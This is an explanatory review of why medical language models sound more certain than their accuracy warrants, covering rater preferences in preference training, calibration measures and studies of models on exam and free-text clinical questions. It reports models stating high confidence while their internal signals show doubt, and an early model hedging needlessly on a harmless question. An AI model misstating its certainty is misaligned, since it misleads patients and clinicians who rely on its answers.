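# Suppressed uncertainty in medical language models when raters prefer confident answers

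## What uncertainty in a medical answer means, and how raters shape a model

A medical language model is an AI system that answers health questions in writing. It may be a general chatbot that people use for this purpose, or a model that its developer has adapted to medicine. Developers usually tune these models using raters, who compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The models often sound more certain than their accuracy warrants. One explanation is that raters prefer confident answers, so tuning trains the models to leave out expressions of uncertainty.

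Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that he has lost six kilograms since the summer without trying and that a blood test showed mild anaemia, and asks whether this is serious. One possible answer is "You have iron-deficiency anaemia, which is common and easy to treat. Take an iron supplement and repeat the blood test in three months." Another is "I can't tell from this whether it is serious. Iron deficiency is a common cause of mild anaemia, but it doesn't explain the weight loss, and the two together sometimes mean bleeding or a cancer in the bowel. An examination and a few more tests would narrow down the cause. See your doctor this week, and go to an emergency department if your stools turn black or you feel faint."

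In *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties*, Frost (2026) also uses weight loss with mild anaemia as an example of a problem whose possible outcomes are unknown at the start. He cites the US National Academy of Medicine's advice for such cases: share the working diagnosis and how certain it is, and tell the patient when and whom to contact if the symptoms persist or no longer fit the diagnosis. By that standard, the hedged answer is clearly better. A gastroenterologist would probably pick it, but a rater without medical training might not. Working through a queue of such pairs, that rater sees one reply that answers the question and one that opens by declining to, and cannot find out what was wrong with the patient, who may be fictional.

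### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is a way to measure whether a model sounds too sure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls a model calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. A model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. This figure describes the whole batch and doesn't identify which 30 answers are wrong.

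Discrimination is the ability to pick out those 30. A confidence score discriminates well if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. Three measures recur in the literature:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.
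- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet on the right answer having the higher number: 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 wins every time.

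Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, get the same 70 right, and differ only in the confidence they state.

| Stated confidence | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 93% on the right answers, 83% on the wrong ones | 30 points | 0.21 | 1.0 |

The model that states 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't help a patient decide whether to trust a particular answer. The model that states 93% and 83% has the worst calibration of the three, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could separate its right answers from its wrong ones without a mistake. Its ECE also depends on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. With five bins instead of ten, both values fall into the same bin and the ECE drops from 30 points to 20. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity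 to binning among the measure's main faults.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score breaks down into calibration, resolution (roughly, how far the confidence values sort answers into more and less accurate groups) and the difficulty of the questions. Because it combines all three, the score is a good overall measure but doesn't show why a model did well or badly, and two of the models above get 0.21 for opposite reasons.

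Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidence scores models report are often on the wrong scale, which doesn't affect ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful once a system is deployed. The answer seems to depend on who reads the score. Software can work perfectly with the badly scaled model by setting its cut-off at 88%, but a patient who reads "I'm 83% sure" will take it as a yes, even though 83% is below that cut-off.

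### Three sources of clinical doubt

The man with anaemia also can't learn from a percentage why the answer is in doubt, and what he should do next depends on the reason. *Conceptualising and Teaching Biomedical Uncertainty to Medical Students* (Lukšaitė, Fricker and colleagues, 2022) restates three kinds of uncertainty that the sociologist Renée Fox described in medical training in the 1950s: nobody can master all of medicine, medicine itself has gaps, and students struggle to tell their own ignorance from the profession's. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a later scheme by Greenhalgh that includes uncertainty in the patient's own story. These schemes suggest dividing a language model's uncertainty into missing facts about the patient, gaps in medicine itself, and medical knowledge the model lacks.

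The man with anaemia has asked a clear question, but he has not mentioned whether he takes aspirin every day or has seen blood in his stools. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates an ambiguous request, which has several readings, from an underspecified one, which has a single reading but lacks the facts needed to answer it. Ambiguity tends to show in the wording, whereas a missing fact does not. Rewriting the question cannot supply that fact, as *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) points out. The remedy is to ask him, or to send him to someone who can examine him.

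Other doubts would remain no matter how many questions were asked. *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* quotes memory-clinic doctors on both kinds. One tells a patient that there is "too little information yet" to determine what is going on. Another, on how fast the disease will develop, says "Nobody knows." In the second case, a good answer gives any available odds and a plan. What counts as unknowable changes over time. Frost notes that until researchers described VEXAS syndrome in 2020, many patients with this inflammatory disease met the criteria for other disorders.

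The model's own ignorance is another source of uncertainty. A model may get this man's iron dose wrong even though the right dose is in any pharmacology reference. The remedy is to look up the fact, abstain (decline to answer), or defer (pass the case to a clinician, who then decides).

Machine-learning papers mostly divide uncertainty into two kinds instead. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that no further knowledge removes, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) gives flare-ups of multiple sclerosis as an example of the aleatoric kind. The split fits medicine badly when a question is underspecified. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count such a question as aleatoric and recommend abstention, but in a consultation a missing fact is often the easiest doubt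 to remove. A model built on that advice would abstain when it should ask for the missing fact, such as whether the patient takes aspirin.

Fox's last category, the difficulty of telling one's own ignorance from medicine's, also applies to models. If a chatbot writes that the cause of a symptom "is unclear", the uncertainty may be medicine's or only the chatbot's. A patient who takes the statement as a fact about medicine has little reason to seek a second opinion.

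### Suppressed and absent uncertainty

Bhise and colleagues propose defining diagnostic uncertainty in clinicians as a subjective perception of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately. That works for people because we can interview them. A model's account of itself is weaker evidence. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, advise treating such self-reports as supplementary, because a plausible written rationale may not reflect what produced the answer.

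Researchers look for an internal signal, which is evidence of a model's doubt that they can measure without relying on its stated confidence. They find it in the probabilities the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), in how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question many times, or in its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in the text, as a percentage or in words. It includes hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", but not a fixed warning like "I am not a doctor", which is the same for every case.

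Suppose someone asks a model the anaemia question twenty times. Eleven replies name iron deficiency, five name bleeding in the bowel and four name chronic inflammation, all in the same assured tone. This is suppressed uncertainty, because the replies differ but none of them expresses doubt. Now suppose that all twenty replies name iron deficiency, that the token probabilities and activations show no doubt either, and that the man has cancer. Here the uncertainty is absent rather than suppressed, but a patient reading one reply could not tell which case applied.

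Suppressed doubt and absent doubt need different remedies. When a model has a signal of uncertainty that its answers don't express, developers can try to tie its wording to that signal. Without such a signal, training the model to sound humbler would only add hedges to right and wrong answers alike. The remedy then has to come from outside the model, through better training data, a literature search, or a clinician's check.

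Some researchers think much of the problem is suppression. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls poor stated confidence a readout failure, meaning that the model has a confidence signal but the text it generates doesn't express it. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues try to explain the mismatch between models' confidence scores and their actual uncertainty, and trace inflated scores to particular components inside small models. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* objects that language models have no capacity for introspection, so "I'm not sure" only means that those words were likely in that context. This may be right about how the words arise, but it matters less than it seems to, because a patient needs the words to track how often the model is wrong, which they could do without introspection.

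The word "suppressed" also implies a cause, which may not be the raters. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small model of classical Chinese that was never trained on people's preferences. The model had an internal signal of uncertainty, but its text never expressed it. Finding that a medical model doesn't express its uncertainty therefore does not show that raters trained it not to.

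### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then put it through several further kinds of training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* places preference training between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it goes like this:

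1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices, until it gives the chosen answers higher scores than the rejected ones.
4. They adjust the first model so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly.

A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. In medicine the raters can be specialists, but *Decoding large language models for radiology* says that the amount of feedback needed from radiologists has so far limited the method's use in their field.

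The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters prefer the unhedged anaemia answer to the hedged one 60 times in 100, the fitted score for the unhedged answer is about 0.4 higher. Training that optimises hard for the score can then amplify this modest preference. The score also doesn't record why the raters chose as they did. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that the reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into a single number, along with the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen.

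Accuracy affects this process only through the rater's judgment. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only the better of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong. In mathematics, a program can check the result and label the pair without a rater's opinion. Most patient questions can't be checked this way, and a rater who can't judge the medical content has to rely on clarity, completeness and tone.

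Raters can also make a model too hesitant. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports this fault in InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers suspected their own instructions, which had told raters to reward "epistemic humility". Whether raters make a model more confident or more hesitant therefore depends partly on what their employer asks of them.

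### The explanation in four links

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave an early version of the whole account, running from raters to training to the people who use the finished system. They describe the bias as one against expressed uncertainty, which is not quite the same as a taste for expressed certainty: a rater may dislike "I'm not sure" and care nothing for "I'm certain". *The Polite Liar* (2025) puts the case more bluntly, arguing that preference data reward fluency and confidence and penalize restraint. Taken apart, the explanation makes four claims:

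1. Raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones that are equally accurate.
2. Reward models learn this preference and give confident answers higher scores.
3. Models trained on those scores hedge less, even where their internal signal shows doubt.
4. Users then rely on the answers, including the wrong ones.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false while the others are true. The two anaemia answers would make a poor test of raters' preferences, since the hedged one is also longer and sends the man to a doctor. A fair test keeps the medical content fixed and varies only the expressed confidence. It also has to use the right raters, as physicians and lay people may well differ. Reward models are simpler to test, by scoring matched pairs and checking which version scores higher. Testing the claim about trained models requires comparing the same model before and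 after preference training and measuring the internal signal both times, because hedging less is appropriate if the model has become more accurate. To learn whether users are misled, researchers have to observe what they do with wrong answers as well as right ones, since general trust in a chatbot that is usually correct may be quite reasonable.

Even if all four claims hold, raters might account for only part of the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, point to another cause, which is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On a four-option exam question, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so developers who tune their models for such scores end up training them to guess. Changing the scoring might fix this problem, which would remain even with different raters.

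For the commercial chatbots that patients mostly use, outsiders can test the early links only indirectly. Companies normally keep their instructions to raters private, according to Lambert, and the path from preference data to a model's behaviour remains largely unaudited. He writes in his book that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

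## Calibration tests on exam questions and clinical vignettes

Outsiders can't see how a company trained its chatbot, but they can measure how much confidence the finished model expresses. They usually use exam questions because these come with an answer key. Researchers ask the model for an answer and a confidence score, then mark the answer against the key. Comparing the scores with the marks over a few hundred questions gives the model's calibration and discrimination. Nobody has to judge free-text replies, so the tests are cheap to run and researchers have done many of them.

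### Stated confidence on right and wrong answers

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Their 1,965 questions consisted of 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, each in its original wording and in two paraphrases by GPT-4. The models had to spread 100 points of confidence over the four options. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong, so a clinician who saw a score of 75% would learn almost nothing about whether to check the answer. The largest gap was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, and four of the 12 models were slightly more confident when wrong.

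Calibration varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 got 49% of the questions right and averaged 82% confidence. Qwen2-72B's average confidence of 57.7% nearly matched its accuracy of 57.8%, but its confidence scores typically strayed about 20 points from that average, and the variation had little to do with whether its answers were right. GPT-4o got 74% right with an average confidence of 63%, so it was underconfident on this test.

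GPT-4o's result probably depends a lot on how the study asked for confidence. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked the same model for a single confidence number on a different set of exam questions. It answered 78% correctly and stated 91% confidence. Accuracy was similar in the two studies, so most of the difference in confidence presumably comes from asking for one number instead of a split over four options. Comparing stated confidence across studies that asked in different ways is therefore risky.

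When researchers ask models to rate their confidence as a single number, the models use only a small part of the scale. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, had nine models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Typical ratings ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, in multiples of five. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports the same pattern on questions about radiology reports. Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, GPT-4o mini chose 9 on 84%, and the correlation between certainty and accuracy never exceeded 0.124.

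### Doubt in the token probabilities

Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer letter. Just before a model writes that letter, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the letters A to E. If C gets 45% and B gets 40%, the model writes C, and it may then state its confidence as 95%. The table shows how well the token probability and the stated confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

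| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

A hospital's software could accept answers from Llama 3.1-70b that score above a cut-off and flag the rest for review. If the score were the model's stated confidence, the software would accept 72% of the wrong answers even at the best cut-off. Switching to token probability, also at its best cut-off, would reduce that to under 10%, but would raise the share of right answers flagged from about a tenth to about a third.

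This is fairly direct evidence of suppressed uncertainty, at least in these nine models. Their token probabilities held information about which answers were less reliable, but most of it was missing from the written ratings. The token probabilities were not well calibrated either. They typically ranged from 93% to 100%, and for GPT-4o they barely improved the Brier score (0.09 against 0.10). They were also less informative where a model had little knowledge. On a licensing exam from mainland China, two models seem to have had little uncertainty to suppress. The AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b, perhaps because these small models were trained on little Chinese text.

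The method also works well only when the whole answer is a single letter. A reply to a patient contains hundreds of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the diagnosis. The developer must also provide access to token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their developers did not offer this access at the time, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.

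### Differences between specialties, question types and patients

A single calibration score for a whole exam can hide large differences between specialties. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. The questions came from MedMCQA, a public collection from Indian medical entrance exams. After each answer, they prompted the model again to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration error was 4.1 points for skin disease and 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

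Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be well represented in training data and have clearer right answers, but they did not control for difficulty. Small samples also add some error. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 90% confidence on each of 100 questions, its accuracy would still differ from 90% by about 2 points on average by chance, which is far too little to explain a 10-point difference.

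Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 questions sorted by specialty and by type, such as diagnosis, treatment or definition. They mostly inferred confidence from how far ten repeated answers agreed, so their results concern an internal signal, not what the models said about themselves. Questions about procedures were among the hardest. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, which its developers had adapted to medicine, was the most accurate model on them, but in the comparison of confidence it had the worst calibration and the worst discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) on the same questions. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got only about half of the obstetrics questions right but had the best discrimination.

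Testoni and Calixto's later study, *Calibrated?* (2026), varied the patient's description instead of the topic. They took 2,364 US licensing questions and added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both, which was not meant to affect the answer. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and again measured confidence by repeated sampling. Adding that the patient "identifies as homosexual" significantly lowered the accuracy of seven of the nine models. OpenBioLLM-70B lost 7.2 percentage points and GPT-5.1 lost 1.4. Using "heterosexual" in the same sentence mostly lowered accuracy less (2.7 and 0.8 points for these two models), so adding any irrelevant sentence explains only part of the loss.

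Calibration also got worse, because confidence usually fell by less than accuracy did. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3 points, but its confidence barely fell. Testoni and Calixto call this a "calibration crisis", which seems too strong for the best models, because GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by only 6% from a base of 0.07. Individual errors can still be serious. In one case without answer options, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis. With the extra sentence, it switched to a kidney disease caused by HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high. A system that sends only low-confidence answers to a clinician for review would not have sent this one.

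### Removing information or adding it in steps

Exam questions normally contain everything needed to answer them, but patients' messages often don't. The man who reported anaemia and weight loss, for example, didn't say whether he takes aspirin. Several research groups have therefore changed the information a model gets.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave 500 MedMCQA questions to GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They present their work as a test of missing clinical information, though they removed no clinical facts. In the first experiment they added increasingly strong warnings, the last of which said that the information might be insufficient and that the model should answer cautiously. Confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 90% and GPT-5's from 81% to 80%.

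Their interpretation of this as a failure to take in uncertainty seems unwarranted for GPT-5. The questions still contained every fact, so the warnings were false, and accuracy didn't drop. GPT-5 was right on 83% of the original questions, so its stated confidence of 81% was about right and there was no good reason for it to be lower. The criticism fits Mistral-7B much better, because it was right half the time but its stated confidence was 97% or more throughout.

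In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. But GPT-5 lowered its average confidence to 69%, while GPT-4o stayed at 86%. GPT-5 gave wrong answers with high confidence (about 80% or more) on 19% of questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Mistral-7B on 76%. So GPT-5 abstained less than GPT-4o but was also less often confidently wrong, and a ranking by abstention alone would not show this. The replacement option was also slightly misleading, because the case still contained enough information to work out the answer, which wasn't on the list. "None of these" would have been fairer, and some models might have picked it more often.

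In the same experiment, Mistral-7B stated almost 100% confidence while its token probabilities averaged 66%, so there was doubt that it didn't express. GPT-4o's token probabilities averaged 88%, slightly above the 86% confidence it stated, so they showed no more doubt than its text did when it was given a list of wrong answers.

For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 new questions meant to trigger a familiar but wrong response. One describes a patient who takes an anticoagulant, the standard lead-up to a brain haemorrhage, but has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a haemorrhage possible. Another asks about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, and o1 proposed a special forehead cuff that doesn't exist. Of the 100 questions, 53 offered the option of seeking more information.

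The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and five physicians averaged 66%. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times and found that even the best models were overconfident, giving consistent answers much more often than their accuracy warranted. They designed the questions to make models fail, so the scores don't measure how often such errors happen in practice. The models also date from January 2025 or earlier. The physicians' results show that these traps can be avoided, though not easily, since most of the five got 20 of the 100 questions wrong.

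In script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, the examinee reads a case and a possible diagnosis, then gets one new fact and says how it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis. For example, the examinee might have to say whether an old wrist fracture makes bowel cancer more or less likely in a man with anaemia. A panel of experienced doctors sets the right answer, which is often that the likelihood doesn't change. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* reports results on 750 such questions from ten datasets. GPT-4o scored 63.6%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview, even though OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

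The published version of that study covered ten models, and the best scored 67.8%, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. The models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. Being too sure that a detail matters is a different kind of overconfidence from being too sure of a wrong answer. Exams may encourage it, since most details in an exam question are there for a reason. With patients, a model that treats every detail as meaningful might dismiss a serious symptom because of a trivial reassuring fact, or raise a false alarm.

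In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases, each running from the first symptoms to treatment. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all with optional reasoning settings switched off. At each step the model had to select all the correct options from a list. Models did best at naming the final diagnosis once the test results were in. They did worst at the start, when they had to list the conditions that could explain the symptoms and often failed more than 80% of the time.

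That figure counts an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so naming seven of eight correct diagnoses would also fail. Average accuracy was about 21 points lower on the early questions than on the final diagnosis, which is a clear but less dramatic weakness. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The results are consistent with this conclusion but do not establish it, because the study did not measure confidence and a model could also fail by listing too many diagnoses. Counting how many diagnoses each model left out and how many it wrongly added would give better evidence.

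### Has better accuracy brought better calibration?

Newer models have smaller calibration errors on exam questions, but part of that improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so its calibration error falls as it gets more answers right, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The last column below shows the calibration error that each of the six models tested by Boie and colleagues would have if it always reported 100% confidence.

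| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | ECE if it always said 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points | 11.4 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points | 11.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points | 14.3 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points | 15.4 points |

Gemini 2.5 did almost exactly as well as it would have by claiming certainty every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had roughly half the error that constant certainty would have given it, while GPT-5-mini, which was equally accurate, reduced that error by only a fifth. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine calibration, and something in how the companies built these models matters too. Boie and colleagues note that calibration improved with size within the GPT-5 family. The raw numbers support this, but GPT-5-nano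 improved on constant certainty by more than GPT-5 did, so GPT-5's lead may mostly reflect its having fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about.

Discrimination doesn't have this problem, but the evidence on it conflicts. Bentegeac and colleagues found that more accurate models were also better at separating right from wrong answers, both by stated confidence and by token probability. *Mind the Gap*, by Testoni and Calixto, used repeated samples and found no such pattern. GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models had good accuracy and calibration in its tests but poor discrimination, sometimes worse than that of small open models. One possible reason is that strong models are consistent in the errors they still make, so repeated samples agree on the wrong answer.

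Larger models haven't been much better calibrated on medical images. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about scans and found all of them overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. In the Qwen3-VL family, going from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 56% to 65% and confidence from 86% to 95%, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. Platt scaling, which uses questions with known answers to map each raw confidence score to a more realistic one, removed most of the calibration error. But it left the order of the scores unchanged, so they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

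Better accuracy seems to have reduced overconfidence mainly on the kinds of questions that models now get right. GPT-5 is close to calibrated on ordinary exam questions, but its stated confidence still averaged 69% when the right answer wasn't among the options. The newest models in these calibration tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late 2025, and their successors could be better or worse calibrated.

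### Limits of exam questions as evidence

Multiple choice probably makes models look better calibrated than they are. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto removed the options from their licensing questions and had three of the models answer in their own words. The figures below exclude cases with an added sentence about identity.

| Model | Accuracy and confidence with options | Accuracy and confidence without options |
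|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89% and 93% | 69% and 90% |
| Qwen3-30B | 73% and 83% | 50% and 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% and 60% | 37% and 71% |

For GPT-5.1, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 4 points to 21 when the answer options were removed. Some of this increase may come from the conversion, since a question written for four options can have several defensible answers without them. Some may also come from the marking, which was done by another model that agreed with a clinician on 89% of a sample. But accuracy fell by about 20 points in all three models, while confidence fell slightly or rose. Patients don't supply a list of options, so the right-hand column is closer to their situation.

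The answer format can also create overconfidence. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* makes this point about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to reply with a single letter and rarely chose "I don't know" where human readers often did. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* found that models often equivocated in free text or told users to look for more information, but could do neither when they had to give a grade. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings*, Claude Sonnet 4 acknowledged diagnostic uncertainty in 78% of its responses to the most complex cases, and o3 in 65%. A model can therefore rate itself 95% on an exam and still hedge in conversation, although these percentages don't show whether the models expressed doubt in the right cases.

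Most of these questions are also public. MedMCQA and the US licensing questions have been online for years, so models may have seen them in training, together with the answers. High confidence in a memorised answer is justified, but it is weak evidence of how well calibrated a model would be on a new patient. The sharp drop on the questions that Kim and colleagues wrote is consistent with memorisation, although those questions were also deliberately tricky. Questions that test factual recall may also overstate the models' clinical ability. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports that, in a 2026 exam on prenatal diagnosis, models matched or beat physicians on factual questions, but the best model trailed the chief physician by up to 25 points on clinical cases.

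Patients rarely ask a chatbot for a confidence rating from 0 to 100; they see the wording of its answer. A model's ratings might be badly calibrated while its wording is reasonable, or the reverse. The ratings are useful for software that sorts answers, but they are only indirect evidence about what a patient would read.

These researchers all tested finished models, so they can't tell what made the models overconfident. Bentegeac and colleagues say models learn from text in which people write "100%" loosely, a cause unrelated to raters. Boie and colleagues think each company's tuning may affect how its models use the scale, but they did not test this. ICT&health's account of the script concordance study, *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, comes closest to the rater explanation. It reports that some methods for making models more helpful had increased their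 overconfidence.

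## Estimating uncertainty in free-text clinical answers

Bentegeac and colleagues found that a model's doubt on an exam question shows in the probability of a single letter, but patients get answers in paragraphs. Suppose a woman writes that she has had chest pain and shortness of breath since a long flight, and a chatbot replies that she has a blood clot in her lung. It could just as well have written "pulmonary embolism", "a PE" or "a clot that has travelled to your lung". If the model gives all its probability to this diagnosis but splits it evenly among these wordings, each wording looks unlikely, and software that measures only the probability of the wording would wrongly flag the diagnosis as uncertain.

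A reply also usually makes several claims. This one might name the clot, trace it to a vein in the leg, give the dose of a blood thinner and say that she can wait until Monday. If the chatbot answered her ten times, it might name the clot every time but give four different doses. A single score for the whole reply would not show that the dose most needs checking. Such replies are also harder to mark as right or wrong, since one may give the right diagnosis and the wrong dose. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, notes that open-ended clinical answers vary in how specific they are and are often partly correct.

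### Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated samples

The method that takes the least computation is to prompt the model to rate its confidence. Doing this after it has answered takes one extra call and works with any chatbot, but the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, as they do on exam questions.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain where the developer provides them. To score a whole reply, software takes the average or lowest token probability. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses two related scores: entropy, which is high when many next tokens were plausible, and perplexity, which is high when the chosen token was improbable. All these scores mix doubt about the diagnosis with doubt about how to phrase it. One way around this is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the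 probability of "yes" as the score, called P(True). This question has a one-word answer, but P(True) is still a single score for everything the reply says.

Researchers can measure sample consistency without access to the model's internals. They ask the same question ten or twenty times, at a temperature (a setting for randomness) that lets the answers vary, and count how many agree with the most common one. This takes ten or twenty times the computation of a single answer, and researchers also need a way to decide which answers agree. A second model can compare the answers, or software can turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how close the lists are.

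### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure of how widely the meanings of the answers spread. It works like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
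3. Software works out each group's share of the answers, $p_i$.
4. It calculates the entropy of those shares, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$.

Suppose that ten replies to the woman with chest pain name pulmonary embolism six times, pneumonia three times and pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) once. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Entropy is measured in nats here because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when ten replies all name pulmonary embolism, however they word it, and 2.30 when they give ten different diagnoses. Simple agreement is 60% in the example and would still be 60% if the other four replies all named pneumonia, but the entropy would drop to 0.67 because the replies would name two diagnoses instead of three.

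This version only counts answers, so it works on any chatbot. The original also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well. They tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning.

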